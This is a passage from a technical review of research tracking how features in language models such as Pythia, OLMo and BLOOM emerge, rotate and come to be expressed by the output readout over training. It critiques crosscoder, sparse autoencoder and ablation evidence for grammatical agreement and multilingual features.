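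The latents' relative effects also keep changing after accuracy levels off. Among the 100 latents with the largest effects in Pythia, the most important are mainly shared by the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens, but many others affect the task at only one of the two. Some of this turnover could be an artifact of the crosscoder, because Minder and colleagues found that L1 crosscoders can split one shared feature into two latents. Bayazit and colleagues list plural-noun latents specific to the 4-billion-token checkpoint and another specific to the 286-billion-token checkpoint, which fires in technical writing. Comparing their decoder directions and firing patterns would show whether they represent different features.

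### Features shared between languages

BLOOM was trained on 46 natural languages, so it can be used to test whether separate features for the same grammatical property merge. At 6 billion tokens, Bayazit and colleagues found a latent for main verbs that fired only in English ([0.78, 0.14, 0.07]). Other latents already fired in several languages, mostly on punctuation. A latent for relative pronouns, including "that", "who" and "que", affected the task about equally at all three checkpoints.

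To measure sharing, they found the ten latents with the largest effects on number agreement in each of six languages and counted how many each pair of languages had in common. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped moderately at 6 billion tokens, slightly less at 55 billion, and much more at 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the other languages. Most of the latents Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets, while the important latents specific to Hindi marked things like possession and whether an action was complete.

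Bayazit and colleagues suggest that Hindi and Arabic stay separate because of their complex agreement systems or their small share of the model's training data. The crosscoder's training data could also contribute. Hindi made up 2% of it, or about 8 million tokens, compared with 140 million for English, so the crosscoder had far fewer examples from which to learn a latent shared with Hindi.

The increase at 341 billion tokens is weak evidence that grammatical features merged. At least seven latents specific to 341 billion tokens appear in both the English and French labelled lists, which cover all the agreement examples in each language. Two detect punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no label. Languages can share latents like these without sharing a representation of plural subjects.

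*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) provides better evidence for merging. It studies neurons that respond to particular concepts in two other sizes of BLOOM. In the smaller model, the overlap between languages grew mainly in layers 10 to 17 and at later checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues' layer 12 falls within that range.

Overlap between languages may not increase steadily. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, identified the 50 neurons that carried the most information about properties such as number and gender in each language. In the BLOOM model of the same size, the overlap between languages almost disappeared at step 400,000 and then recovered. The model's performance also dropped at that checkpoint, even in English. The checkpoint came after more than 200 billion tokens, between Bayazit and colleagues'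 checkpoints at 55 and 341 billion. Wang and colleagues caution that the collapse may come from an error in saving the checkpoint, and they found duplicates among BLOOM's released checkpoints.

### Agreement across a prepositional phrase

Ge and colleagues used their own crosscoder to study subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They chose their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, which covers 32 checkpoints and so gives a much more detailed history than three checkpoints would.

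Instead of comparing a latent's activation with zero, they compared it with the activation on a matching sentence $\tilde x$ whose subject has the opposite number:

$$\mathrm{attr}_i^\theta = \big[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. They also averaged the gradient over ten points between the two sentences. A latent that fires equally on "teacher" and "teachers" scores zero under this formula, even if the model relies on it to recognize a noun. Setting activations to zero, as Bayazit and colleagues do, can give such a latent a large effect. This may be one reason their lists contain detectors with no obvious connection to grammatical number.

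The first important latents to emerge were two for plural nouns, one of which specialized in plural subjects. A latent for compound subjects and for phrases that follow a noun emerged next, then two that fire at the end of such phrases, the second more accurately than the first. This order makes sense because the model has to represent the subject's number before it can use that number to predict the verb at "desk". The phrase-end latents must also respond somehow to the subject's number, or the difference in the formula would be zero.

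Each of the last three latents in turn made the largest contribution. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing one component with another. But the two phrase-end latents could be one feature that the dictionary has split, like the three latents for repeated text. If their decoder vectors were nearly parallel around the time one overtook the other, the simpler explanation would be a single feature whose firing pattern gradually improved.

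Ge and colleagues then ranked the latents by average attribution over all checkpoints and removed either the highest-ranked ones or all the others. At checkpoints throughout training, removing tens of latents out of 98,304 was enough to disrupt agreement, and keeping only tens was enough to restore it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect. The results were similar for other agreement sentences, for two more Pythia seeds and for a GPT-2 run.

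One exception was a task that requires the model to work out which of two people receives an object. Removing the top latents lowered performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task depends on interactions among more features, including ones that don't differ between the two versions of a sentence.

Ranking by the average over checkpoints favours latents that matter early, because so many of the 32 checkpoints come from early in training. A latent that became important only near the end could rank low even if the final model relied on it heavily.

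### How strong the causal evidence is

Bayazit and colleagues also checked their gradient estimates against real ablations. They removed the top ten latents one at a time and compared how large the resulting changes were at two checkpoints. The average rank correlation between the ratio of these changes and the relative indirect effect was 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. For relative decoder norms, the correlation was lower, at 0.787 and 0.843. It was lowest for Pythia's earliest pair of checkpoints, where it averaged 0.710 and was only 0.316 on one test, so a feature's presence is an especially poor guide to its use early in training.

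The check covers only latents that ranked highly by gradient, so it can't find important ones that ranked low. It also removes latents one at a time, which misses backups. If either of two latents can supply the subject's number, removing one may not affect agreement, even though removing both would break it. Ge and colleagues' ablations handle this better because they remove latents in groups, and a later section describes a test that removes persistent features together.

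An intervention can establish that a latent matters for subject-verb agreement, but the latent's label is less certain. A label such as "plural nouns in technical writing" comes from a person reading the examples that activate the latent most strongly, and the latent may affect the verb through weaker activations on other text.

The choice of checkpoints limits how precisely the study can date when a latent starts to matter. In Pythia, the interval from 4 to 286 billion tokens covers more than 98% of training, so a latent specific to the final checkpoint could have started to matter at 5 billion tokens or at 250 billion. Choosing checkpoints at jumps also makes large differences between them likely. Comparing two checkpoints from a flat stretch of training would show how many checkpoint-specific latents the method finds when little is changing.

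*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) covers part of this interval by intervening on neurons and attention heads instead of latents. It studies Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M, counting a pair of sentences as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. No model reached 2% by step 512, which is Bayazit and colleagues' 1-billion-token checkpoint, because the models always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B scored 99%. The early token detectors were therefore present before the model could handle agreement across a phrase, though it may have learned which verb usually follows "men".

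At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons at the subject noun that accounted for at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. They tested each group by replacing its activations with averages and by swapping in activations from the sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. They used the same two tests to find the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.

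| Pythia-1B step | Neurons needed at the subject | Most important head (share of the effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 (49%) |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 (51%) |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 (43%) |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 (41%) |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 (55%) |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 (67%) |

This confirms by direct intervention that the mechanism keeps changing after accuracy levels off. It has mostly finished concentrating into fewer neurons by step 18,000, or 38 billion tokens. The later groups also come largely from the earlier ones. Of the 83 neurons at step 5,000, 70 were already among the 555 at step 2,000. Yao and colleagues' results therefore look more like a large group shrinking than new components replacing old ones. Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoint-specific latents suggest more turnover, but they come from all positions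 in the sentence and from a dictionary that may split one feature into several.

The heads in layers 13 and 15 also come well after layer 8, where Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder reads Pythia's activations. A plural-noun latent at layer 8 could therefore gain or lose influence when a different head takes over, even if the latent's firing pattern and decoder vector stayed the same. Distinguishing a change in the latent from a change in the heads would require measuring the latent's effect while holding each head's output fixed, as Yao and colleagues did for individual neurons.

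## When the output layer learns to express what the model encodes

The readout, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token, is the last step between a latent and the model's answer. It starts out random, like the rest of the model, and has to be learned. In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues argue that dating a capability by the model's answers therefore conflates when the hidden state comes to encode the information with when the readout learns to express it.

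Their first example is the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Applying the final checkpoint's readout to the same hidden state makes "are" more probable.

### Splitting a change in a logit

The logit of token $v$ is $\ell_v = h\cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_v$ is the token's row in the readout. If these become $h'$ and $w'_v$ at a later checkpoint, the logit changes by

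$$\ell'_v - \ell_v = (h'-h)\cdot w_v + h\cdot(w'_v-w_v) + (h'-h)\cdot(w'_v-w_v).$$

The first term is the old readout applied to the change in the hidden state. The second is the change in the readout applied to the old hidden state. The third is nonzero only if both change. The same formula holds for the margin between two answers if $w$ stands for the difference between their rows.

Suppose $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ is the output vector for "are" minus the one for "is". At an early checkpoint, $h=(2,1)$ and $w=(-1,1)$, so the margin $h \cdot w$ is −1 and the model answers "is". At a later checkpoint, $h=(3,1)$ and $w=(1,1)$, so the margin is 4 and the model answers "are".

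| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | $(1,0)\cdot(-1,1)$ | −1 |
| Readout | $(2,1)\cdot(2,0)$ | +4 |
| Joint | $(1,0)\cdot(2,0)$ | +2 |

The old readout scores the change in the hidden state as harmful (−1), and the new one scores it as helpful (−1 + 2 = +1). Someone who looks only at the answers sees a switch from wrong to right and can't tell which part of the model caused it.

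He and colleagues use two measurements to separate the parts. A readout swap keeps the hidden state and scores it with another checkpoint's readout. Here the swap gives a margin of 3, so the early state would already produce "are" with the other readout. A linear probe skips the readout and learns to predict, say, the subject's number from the hidden state. They call information available once a probe can decode it, and natively expressed once the model's own readout scores the correct answer higher. Information can be available without being natively expressed because a probe learns its own direction in the hidden state, while the readout can use only the difference between its two answer rows.

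### A crosscoder fitted to weights

To track the readout itself, He and colleagues fit a crosscoder to its rows across 32 checkpoints at once, instead of to activations. Four of them had already fitted an SAE to the readout rows of a single model in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), to explain why a hidden state favours one token over another.

Let $x_v^{(t)}$ be token $v$'s row at checkpoint $t$, after subtracting the average row and rescaling. Each token gets one code, computed from its rows at all the checkpoints, and each checkpoint has its own decoder:

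$$z_v = \sum_t \big(x_v^{(t)}E^{(t)} + b_E^{(t)}\big), \qquad \hat x_v^{(t)} = b_D^{(t)} + \sum_i a_{v,i}^{(t)} D_i^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_{v,i}^{(t)}$ is the token's code for latent $i$ after the JumpReLU gate. The gate and the sparsity penalty are the ones Ge and colleagues used. Subtracting the average row doesn't change the model's predictions, because it shifts all the logits equally.

A latent is now a group of output tokens whose rows share a direction. If a latent is active for "are", "were" and "have", a hidden state with a component along its decoder direction raises all three logits together, and the decoder norm determines how much. Fitting the dictionary requires only the saved weights, not text, and rare tokens count as much as common ones.

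The dictionaries explain 81% to 92% of the variance in the readout rows of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the dictionaries are large. Pythia-1B's has 3.2 billion weights, almost as many as the 3.3 billion numbers it reconstructs (50,304 rows of 2,048 numbers at each of 32 checkpoints). He and colleagues also tested two dictionaries on eight checkpoints left out of the fit, interpolating between neighbouring decoders, and reconstruction was mostly almost as good. But all eight come from step 10,000 or later, well after the period the paper is about.

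### When the readout reorganizes

The reorganization score combines six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints:

- how much decoder norms change
- how much firing rates change
- how far decoder directions rotate
- how far they move towards or away from their final directions
- how many latents enter or leave the group with the largest norms
- how many latents reach their peak norm

He and colleagues sum each measure over windows in which the step number roughly triples, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 across windows, and take the geometric mean of the six measures. The geometric mean is high only if every measure is fairly high. If five measures are 1 and one is 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.46, while the ordinary average is 0.84.

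The circular-shift null estimates how often six unrelated measures would peak together by chance. It shifts each measure's history by a different random amount, wrapping the end around to the start, which keeps the shape of every history but breaks their alignment. With 200 draws, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The researchers also resampled the latents 400 times to check how stable the choice of window was.

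| Model | Selected window (steps) | $p$ | Resamples choosing the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 512–1,600 | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia-1B | 512–1,600 | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512–1,600 | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000–28,000 | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

The Pythia window runs from 0.4% to 1.1% of training. OLMo's window runs from 1% to 3% of its main pretraining stage. Its location is very stable, but the six measures don't coincide there more than chance could explain. Each Pythia model also had 24 candidate windows, so 0.04 is weak evidence if the $p$-values aren't corrected for picking the best one.

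The Pythia window is better supported because it is consistent across dictionaries. Of 21 dictionaries with different widths, penalties and seeds, 20 gave this window and the other gave the next one. At most 2% of latents peak in the Pythia window, which is mainly where latents that peaked between steps 16 and 128 decay.

Measures that need no dictionary also show large early changes, though not at exactly the same time. The readout's main directions move most just before the window, at the checkpoint pair ending at step 256 or 512. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared the input and output matrices of an OLMo-1B model. By step 20,000, the output vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors, and most of this difference arose in the first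 few thousand steps. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (Shehper and Vaswani, 2026) measured how far the readout and the hidden states of 3-billion-parameter models concentrate on the same directions. In a 10,000-step run with Adam, this alignment peaked near step 900 and then slowly declined.

He and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-160M's readout rows to recognize 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet. Median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) at step 0 to 87% at the end of training. They counted a category as decodable if accuracy was at least 55% or 5 points above its starting value, whichever was higher, for three checkpoints in a row. All 35 categories met this low threshold by step 1,000, and 33 had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000.

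Part of the accuracy came from near-duplicates, such as "dog" and "Dog", being split between the training and test data. In a category, 37% of the test tokens had such a variant in the training data. Keeping variants on the same side of the split lowered the final median accuracy to 84%, but 34 categories were still decodable by step 1,000.

A stricter measure than probing gives later dates. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared distances between word vectors with human judgments of similarity. In Pythia-12B, the agreement approached its final level within about 10,000 steps, and the output vectors behaved much like the input ones. The measure is stricter because it requires the distances between many pairs of words to be roughly right, whereas a probe needs only one direction that separates animals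 from everything else.

### Available but not yet expressed

On agreement tasks, the hidden states are ahead of the answers at step 512. These are accuracies on two-choice items, where chance is 0.50:

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 | Own readout, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" (are/is) | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
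| Pythia-6.9B, "The judge by the street" (appears/appear) | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-6.9B, reflexive pronouns (herself/himself) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-1B, "The keys to the cabinet" (are/is) | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" (likes/like) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Reflexive pronouns are an exception, since the probe and the model's answers improve together. The probe's lead in the two simpler agreement tasks may also be short, because the model's answers have already improved by step 1,000 and Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

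For other tasks, the information is available before any training. A probe on the untrained Pythia-6.9B can identify which of two people in a story should receive an object (0.92) and which of two numbers is larger (0.86). Token identity and order are enough to do this, and random layers preserve both. The step 0 column is therefore essential to any claim that a model learns to encode something before it learns to express it.

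A model that scores at chance may also still express the feature in its logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example in which a model always picks the same answer while its logits perfectly reveal the right one. For agreement, suppose the margin for "are" over "is" is −1 after plural subjects and −3 after singular ones. The model always answers "is" and scores 50%, but moving the cutoff from 0 to −2 would raise its score to 100%. Yao and colleagues found a one-sided preference like this in Pythia at step 512, where the models always chose the singular verb. On balanced items, an accuracy as low as the 0.22 in the table also means that the output depends on the subject's number, though in the wrong direction.

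So part of the gap at step 512 could be a bias towards one answer that the readout has not yet corrected. He and colleagues could check this by measuring how well the raw margins separate singular from plural subjects, regardless of the cutoff. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a related test on Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that assign tasks to six names and then ask for one of them. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the logits of the candidate answers. On the final checkpoint's errors, both decoders did poorly, at 14% and 18% correct, and neither was detectably better.

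*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports a second case, on a very different task, in which information was available inside the model before the model could express it. The researchers added a vector to OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the released base model, the answers had reached 89.6%. The probe scored 37.2% before any training, so some of the signal was again there from the start. The probe also read the activations at layer 24, so the delay could come from the 39 later layers or from the readout.

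Swapping readouts between checkpoints tests the readout more directly. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's step-256 readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the prediction loss by 1.50 nats, with the hidden states unchanged. For step-512 hidden states, the loss fell by 0.15 nats. But only 2.3% of the scored tokens were English, and Pythia learned mostly from English. On English text at step 256, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73 nats. The readout's lag in general prediction therefore occurs largely in languages that the model had barely seen.

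The "keys to the cabinet" example is also fragile. On agreement items at step 1,000, using the final readout raises Pythia-1B's accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. He and colleagues then rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. A rotation preserves the angles and distances between token rows, so a gain that came from a better arrangement of the rows should survive it. Accuracy instead fell to 0.566, so the gain depends on how the final readout happens to be oriented relative to the early hidden states.

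The same caution applies to the most striking result from the dictionary. Removing eight of its 24,576 latents from the reconstructed final readout lowered agreement accuracy on the step-1,000 states from 0.900 to 0.487, and keeping only those eight gave 0.938. This locates the agreement margin in one pairing of an early state with a late readout.

All these tasks compare two tokens and leave out the other 50,000. At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 75% of sentences like "The author that admires the senators", but the right verb is never its top prediction.

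Even so, the step-512 gap matters for causal measurements. Bayazit and colleagues' three-way Pythia-1B comparison uses step 512 as its first checkpoint and computes indirect effects from the model's output probabilities. A latent for plural subjects could be well formed at that step and still have a small effect, because the readout doesn't yet use number to choose the right verb form. Dates from attention patterns avoid this problem. Aoyama and colleagues date the onset of induction heads in Pythia from both attention and accuracy, and the two dates are only about 60 steps apart, so for copying, the computation after the attention head appears to add little delay.

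### Changing the readout's learning rate

To find out what sets the readout's timing, He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate. The fourth kept the normal rate but shortened the whole model's warmup from 1,430 to 715 steps.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which latents peak | Step of greatest change in norms | Final loss (nats) |
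|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |
| 1×, half the warmup | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

A faster readout develops earlier. At step 128, the 4× model's loss was 1.20 nats below the 1× model's and 2.08 nats below the 0.25× model's, but all four models finished within 0.06 nats of one another at step 4,769. Comparing training recipes at step 128 would therefore have shown a large advantage that had almost disappeared by the end of the runs.

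The gap between availability and expression also closed sooner with a faster readout. It had closed by step 1,024 in every run except the slowest, which took until step 2,048. The probe here predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, so the result doesn't show that grammar would behave the same way.

The warmup result is weaker than it looks because the expected shift in the median peak is too small to detect. Each early checkpoint comes at twice the step number of the previous one, and a fourfold change in the readout's learning rate moved the peak by one checkpoint. Halving the length of a linear warmup doubles the learning rate at each early step, which on the same scale would move the peak by half a checkpoint. Other measures did change. The gap between the probe and the model's answers was smaller at steps 256 and 512, and the share of latents that peak early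 and then decay rose from 22% to 44%.

Each condition had only one training run. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Gradients reach the rest of the model through the readout, so changing the readout's learning rate also changes the hidden states.

### How the earliest checkpoints shape the dictionary

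He et al. sorted latents by the shape of their norm curves. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% were early-decaying, meaning strong near the start of training and much weaker later. OLMo-2-7B had very few, but this may not reflect a real difference between the models, because the first OLMo checkpoint they used is from step 150, while the first Pythia checkpoint is from step 0.

In a second Pythia-1B dictionary, fitted to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, the share of early-decaying latents fell to 0.02%. Cutting the early part off the original dictionary's curves still left 25.4% classed as early-decaying. The model and the rule for sorting curves were the same in both cases, so the difference came from which latents the dictionary learned.

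A likely reason is that the first nine of the 32 checkpoints, up to step 128, are nearly the same random matrix, because warmup keeps the early updates very small. The dictionary has to reconstruct nine near-copies of the random starting rows, so it can lower its loss considerably by using latents for them. Those latents fade as training overwrites the rows. He and colleagues suggest instead that early-decaying latents may record the stage at which the model predicts from word frequencies. Comparing the latents' contributions at step 128 with the rows at step 0 would help decide between the two explanations.

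The shares also depend on the dictionary's width and penalty. In Pythia-160M, early-decaying latents made up between 7% and 46% across these settings, though different seeds with the same settings agreed to within about one percentage point.

The same risk applies to crosscoders fitted to activations. The 32 checkpoints used by Ge and colleagues include the same early ones, and their initialization latents, which are strong at step 0 and slowly decline, look much like the early-decaying group. Random embeddings make tokens decodable at step 0, so these latents describe something real. But the number of these latents, and the number of the model's features that seem to decline, may depend on how many near-copies of the untrained model were included in the fit. Refitting without the checkpoints before step 256 would test this, and any study that reports shares of early or vanishing features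 should include such a refit.

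## How feature directions rotate after features appear

The readout swaps in *Learning to Read Out* worked or failed depending on how the readout happened to be oriented relative to the hidden states. Comparing decoder directions between checkpoints raises the same problem, because those directions turn during training. The usual measure of rotation is the cosine similarity between latent $i$'s decoder vectors at checkpoints $s$ and $t$:

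$$c_i(s,t) = \frac{W_i^s\cdot W_i^t}{\lVert W_i^s\rVert\,\lVert W_i^t\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 0.7 means a direction has turned 46 degrees, and 0.3 means it has turned 73 degrees. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so even 0.15 would be very unlikely by chance. Real decoder vectors can have higher cosines than random directions because of the average activation, so the cosine between *different* latents at the two checkpoints is a safer baseline than zero.

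### Measurements from three kinds of dictionary

Ge and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of emergent latents in Pythia-160M across all 32 checkpoints. On average, a latent's directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. The directions then turned more slowly, and at the end of training they were still clearly similar to those just after step 1,000.

However, emergent latents have decoder norms close to zero before step 1,000, so their early directions may not represent anything in the model. Ge and colleagues also give each latent the same starting decoder vector at every checkpoint, and the vectors for early checkpoints change little if the latent's gate stays shut there. The sharp turn could therefore be the difference between a leftover starting vector and a learned one, which would mean that it shows new features forming rather than existing ones rotating. Initialization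 latents have large norms both before and after step 1,000, so their cosines would show whether existing features also rotated.

Xu and colleagues measured the cosine between each latent's direction and its final direction in their series of SAEs for Pythia-410M. The cosine was low or flat at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off at a high value. It has to end at 1, so it would rise even if the turning never slowed. But the plateau suggests that the turning does slow down, because a direction that wandered at a constant rate would approach its final value mostly near the end. If its cosine with the final direction started at 0.05, it would be about 0.22 halfway through training and 0.74 after 90% of it.

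They also traced the paths of individual decoder vectors and used each latent's top examples to mark the point after which its meaning no longer changed. The vectors kept moving after that. Some of this movement could come from the SAEs, since each one trains further on new activations. Training one SAE for longer on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much.

Stecher and colleagues found the widest gap between how early a feature's meaning forms and how early its direction does. At step 1,000, the firing patterns of the roughly 50 long-lasting latents in each model already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to the final ones. The directions approached their final values over the rest of training.

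Part of this gap arises because they matched latents by firing pattern alone, which favours latents whose firing is stable. Independent SAEs can also assign different directions to latents that fire alike, as Suvorikova and colleagues found even for SAEs trained on the same model. That would lower the cosines at every checkpoint, but it doesn't explain why the cosines rise over training.

### How meaning can stay fixed while direction moves

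Later layers detect a feature by taking dot products with its direction. Suppose the direction is $d = (1,0)$ and a neuron in the next layer reads it with weights $u = (2,0)$, so the neuron receives 2 for each unit of the feature. If $d$ turns to $(0,1)$ and $u$ turns to $(0,2)$, the neuron still receives 2. In general, for any rotation $R$,

$$(Ru)\cdot(Rd) = u\cdot d.$$

A feature's direction and the layers that read it never have to change much at once. If the direction turns by 0.01 degrees per training step, it takes 9,000 steps to turn 90 degrees, and the layers have only a tiny mismatch to correct at each step.

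The same argument applies to the entire residual stream. If we rotate the output of every component that writes to the stream by $R$, and rotate the weights of every component that reads from it to match, all the dot products and the model's predictions stay the same. In Pythia, this holds exactly only for rotations that don't change the direction whose coordinates are all equal, because the model's normalization step subtracts the average of the coordinates.

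The loss therefore stays the same under such a joint rotation, so its gradient neither drives the rotation nor reverses it. A rotation of the whole space has to arise as a side effect of other learning, or from the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes.

Individual features can also rotate. In the toy model whose features shifted from a square to a pentagon arrangement, the existing features rotated to make room for a new one, and the output weights rotated with them.

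### Shared and individual rotation

A low cosine similarity between a feature's directions at two checkpoints can mean that the whole space rotated or that the feature moved relative to the others, and only the second changes how features interfere with one another.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment separates the two. Let $X_s$ and $X_t$ contain the activations of two checkpoints on the same tokens, one token per row, after subtracting each checkpoint's average. The method finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings them as close together as possible:

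$$R = \arg\min_{R^{T}R=I}\lVert X_sR - X_t\rVert_F.$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The solution is $R = UV^{T}$, where $X_s^{T}X_t = U\Sigma V^{T}$ is the singular value decomposition. No shared rotation can explain the difference that remains after applying $R$.

Take two features in a plane, A at 0 degrees and B at 90, and suppose that they are equally common and equally strong.

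| What happens | New angles of A and B | Cosines before alignment | Best shared rotation | Cosines after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plane turns by 60° | 60°, 150° | 0.50, 0.50 | 60° | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Only B turns by 60° | 0°, 150° | 1.00, 0.50 | 30° | 0.87, 0.87 |

B's raw cosine is 0.50 in both rows, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Alignment removes the shared turn completely. When only B moves, alignment leaves a mismatch but splits it equally between A and B, so A also appears to have turned by 30 degrees. With thousands of features, one feature turning on its own would barely affect the fit, but a few very strong ones could shift it. Massive activations would be a particular concern because the method minimizes squared error.

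Another check, which requires no fitting, is to compute each latent's cosines with the other latents at the same checkpoint and see whether they change between checkpoints. A shared rotation leaves the angle between A and B at 90 degrees, while B's individual movement widens it to 150. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) provides the theory behind this check by showing that if two models approximately preserve the dot products between items, an orthogonal transformation can align them closely.

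Ge et al., Xu et al. and Stecher et al. all report raw cosines, so their results combine the rotation shared by all features with the rotation of individual features. Sawmya et al. used Procrustes alignment, but to compare models of different sizes rather than different training steps. McCann (2026) applied it within a training run in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*.

McCann took an SAE for layer 3 of a Pythia-70M model at step 3,000 and applied it to activations from step 143,000. The fraction of variance explained was −0.86, much worse than always predicting the average activation. After one Procrustes rotation, the same SAE reached 0.73, compared with 0.907 when an SAE reconstructed activations from its own checkpoint. Much of the mismatch was therefore a single rotation shared across the activation space.

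McCann also reports how far the fitted rotation was from no rotation at all: $\lVert R-I\rVert_F = 16.81$. In $d$ dimensions, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

$$1-\frac{\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2}{2d},$$

which is about 0.72 for $d = 512$. A typical direction therefore turned by about 44 degrees. Raw decoder cosines of around 0.7 between these two checkpoints could arise without any feature moving relative to the others.

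That angle may be too large, because the fit is nearly arbitrary in dimensions that the activations hardly use. In McCann's small bracket-matching model, for example, the same formula gives an average rotation of 81 degrees at the input embedding between two checkpoints, yet the SAE still explained at least 90% of the variance there without any alignment. Most of the embedding's 64 dimensions are empty, because the inputs contain only nine distinct tokens and a six-dimensional position code.

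Good reconstruction after alignment also doesn't prove that individual features match. In the same small model, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the activations. Comparing when latents fire is a stricter test. Between different Pythia-70M seeds, alignment raised the average firing correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so many latents still fired differently. McCann doesn't report this correlation for the two checkpoints and describes the checkpoint comparison as a single data point.

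### Does the transplant test show what it claims?

Stecher and colleagues tried to measure how much the late changes in direction matter. In the final SAEs, they replaced only the decoder vectors of the long-lasting latents with those from step 1,000. In a second version, they replaced only the encoder weights. The increases in prediction loss below exclude the increase caused by using the SAEs' reconstructions.

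| Change to the long-lasting latents | Pythia-160M (nats) | Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Use step-1,000 decoder directions | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Use step-1,000 encoder weights | 0.58 | 0.44 |

They conclude that most of these latents' importance comes from how their directions adjust after step 1,000. But the old directions would also fail if the whole space had rotated while the features kept their positions relative to one another, because the final model's later layers are fitted to the new orientation and the old vectors are still in the previous one.

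The size of the error from substituting the old directions doesn't help decide between these explanations. Suppose a latent should add a vector of length $f$, and we replace it with a vector of the same length whose cosine with the correct one is $c$. The squared error is $2f^2(1-c)$, compared with $f^2$ for removing the latent, so substitution causes a larger error than removal whenever $c$ is below 0.5. At step 1,000 the cosines were close to random, so random vectors should cause about as much error as the old directions did. Stecher and colleagues don't report a control with random vectors.

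The encoder result points to the same problem. They argue that firing patterns were largely settled by step 1,000, yet using the encoder weights from that step, which produce those patterns, did 64% as much damage as removal in the smaller model and 85% as much in the larger one. The patterns can stay the same while the weights needed to detect them change, and either kind of rotation would cause this.

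The matching also has a gap at step 1,000, when 14 of the 51 long-lasting latents in Pythia-160M and 20 of the 49 in Pythia-410M had not yet appeared. These latents have no matched ancestor at that step, so it is unclear which old direction they received.

The experiment shows that the step-1,000 vectors are unusable in the final model without alignment. To show that features moved individually, one would fit a Procrustes rotation between the two checkpoints, apply it to the old vectors and repeat the transplant. If the damage nearly disappeared, the movement was mostly shared across features. McCann's result suggests that alignment would undo much of the damage, but it comes from a smaller model and starts at step 3,000, after the turn that Ge and colleagues describe.

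### Probes and steering vectors at other checkpoints

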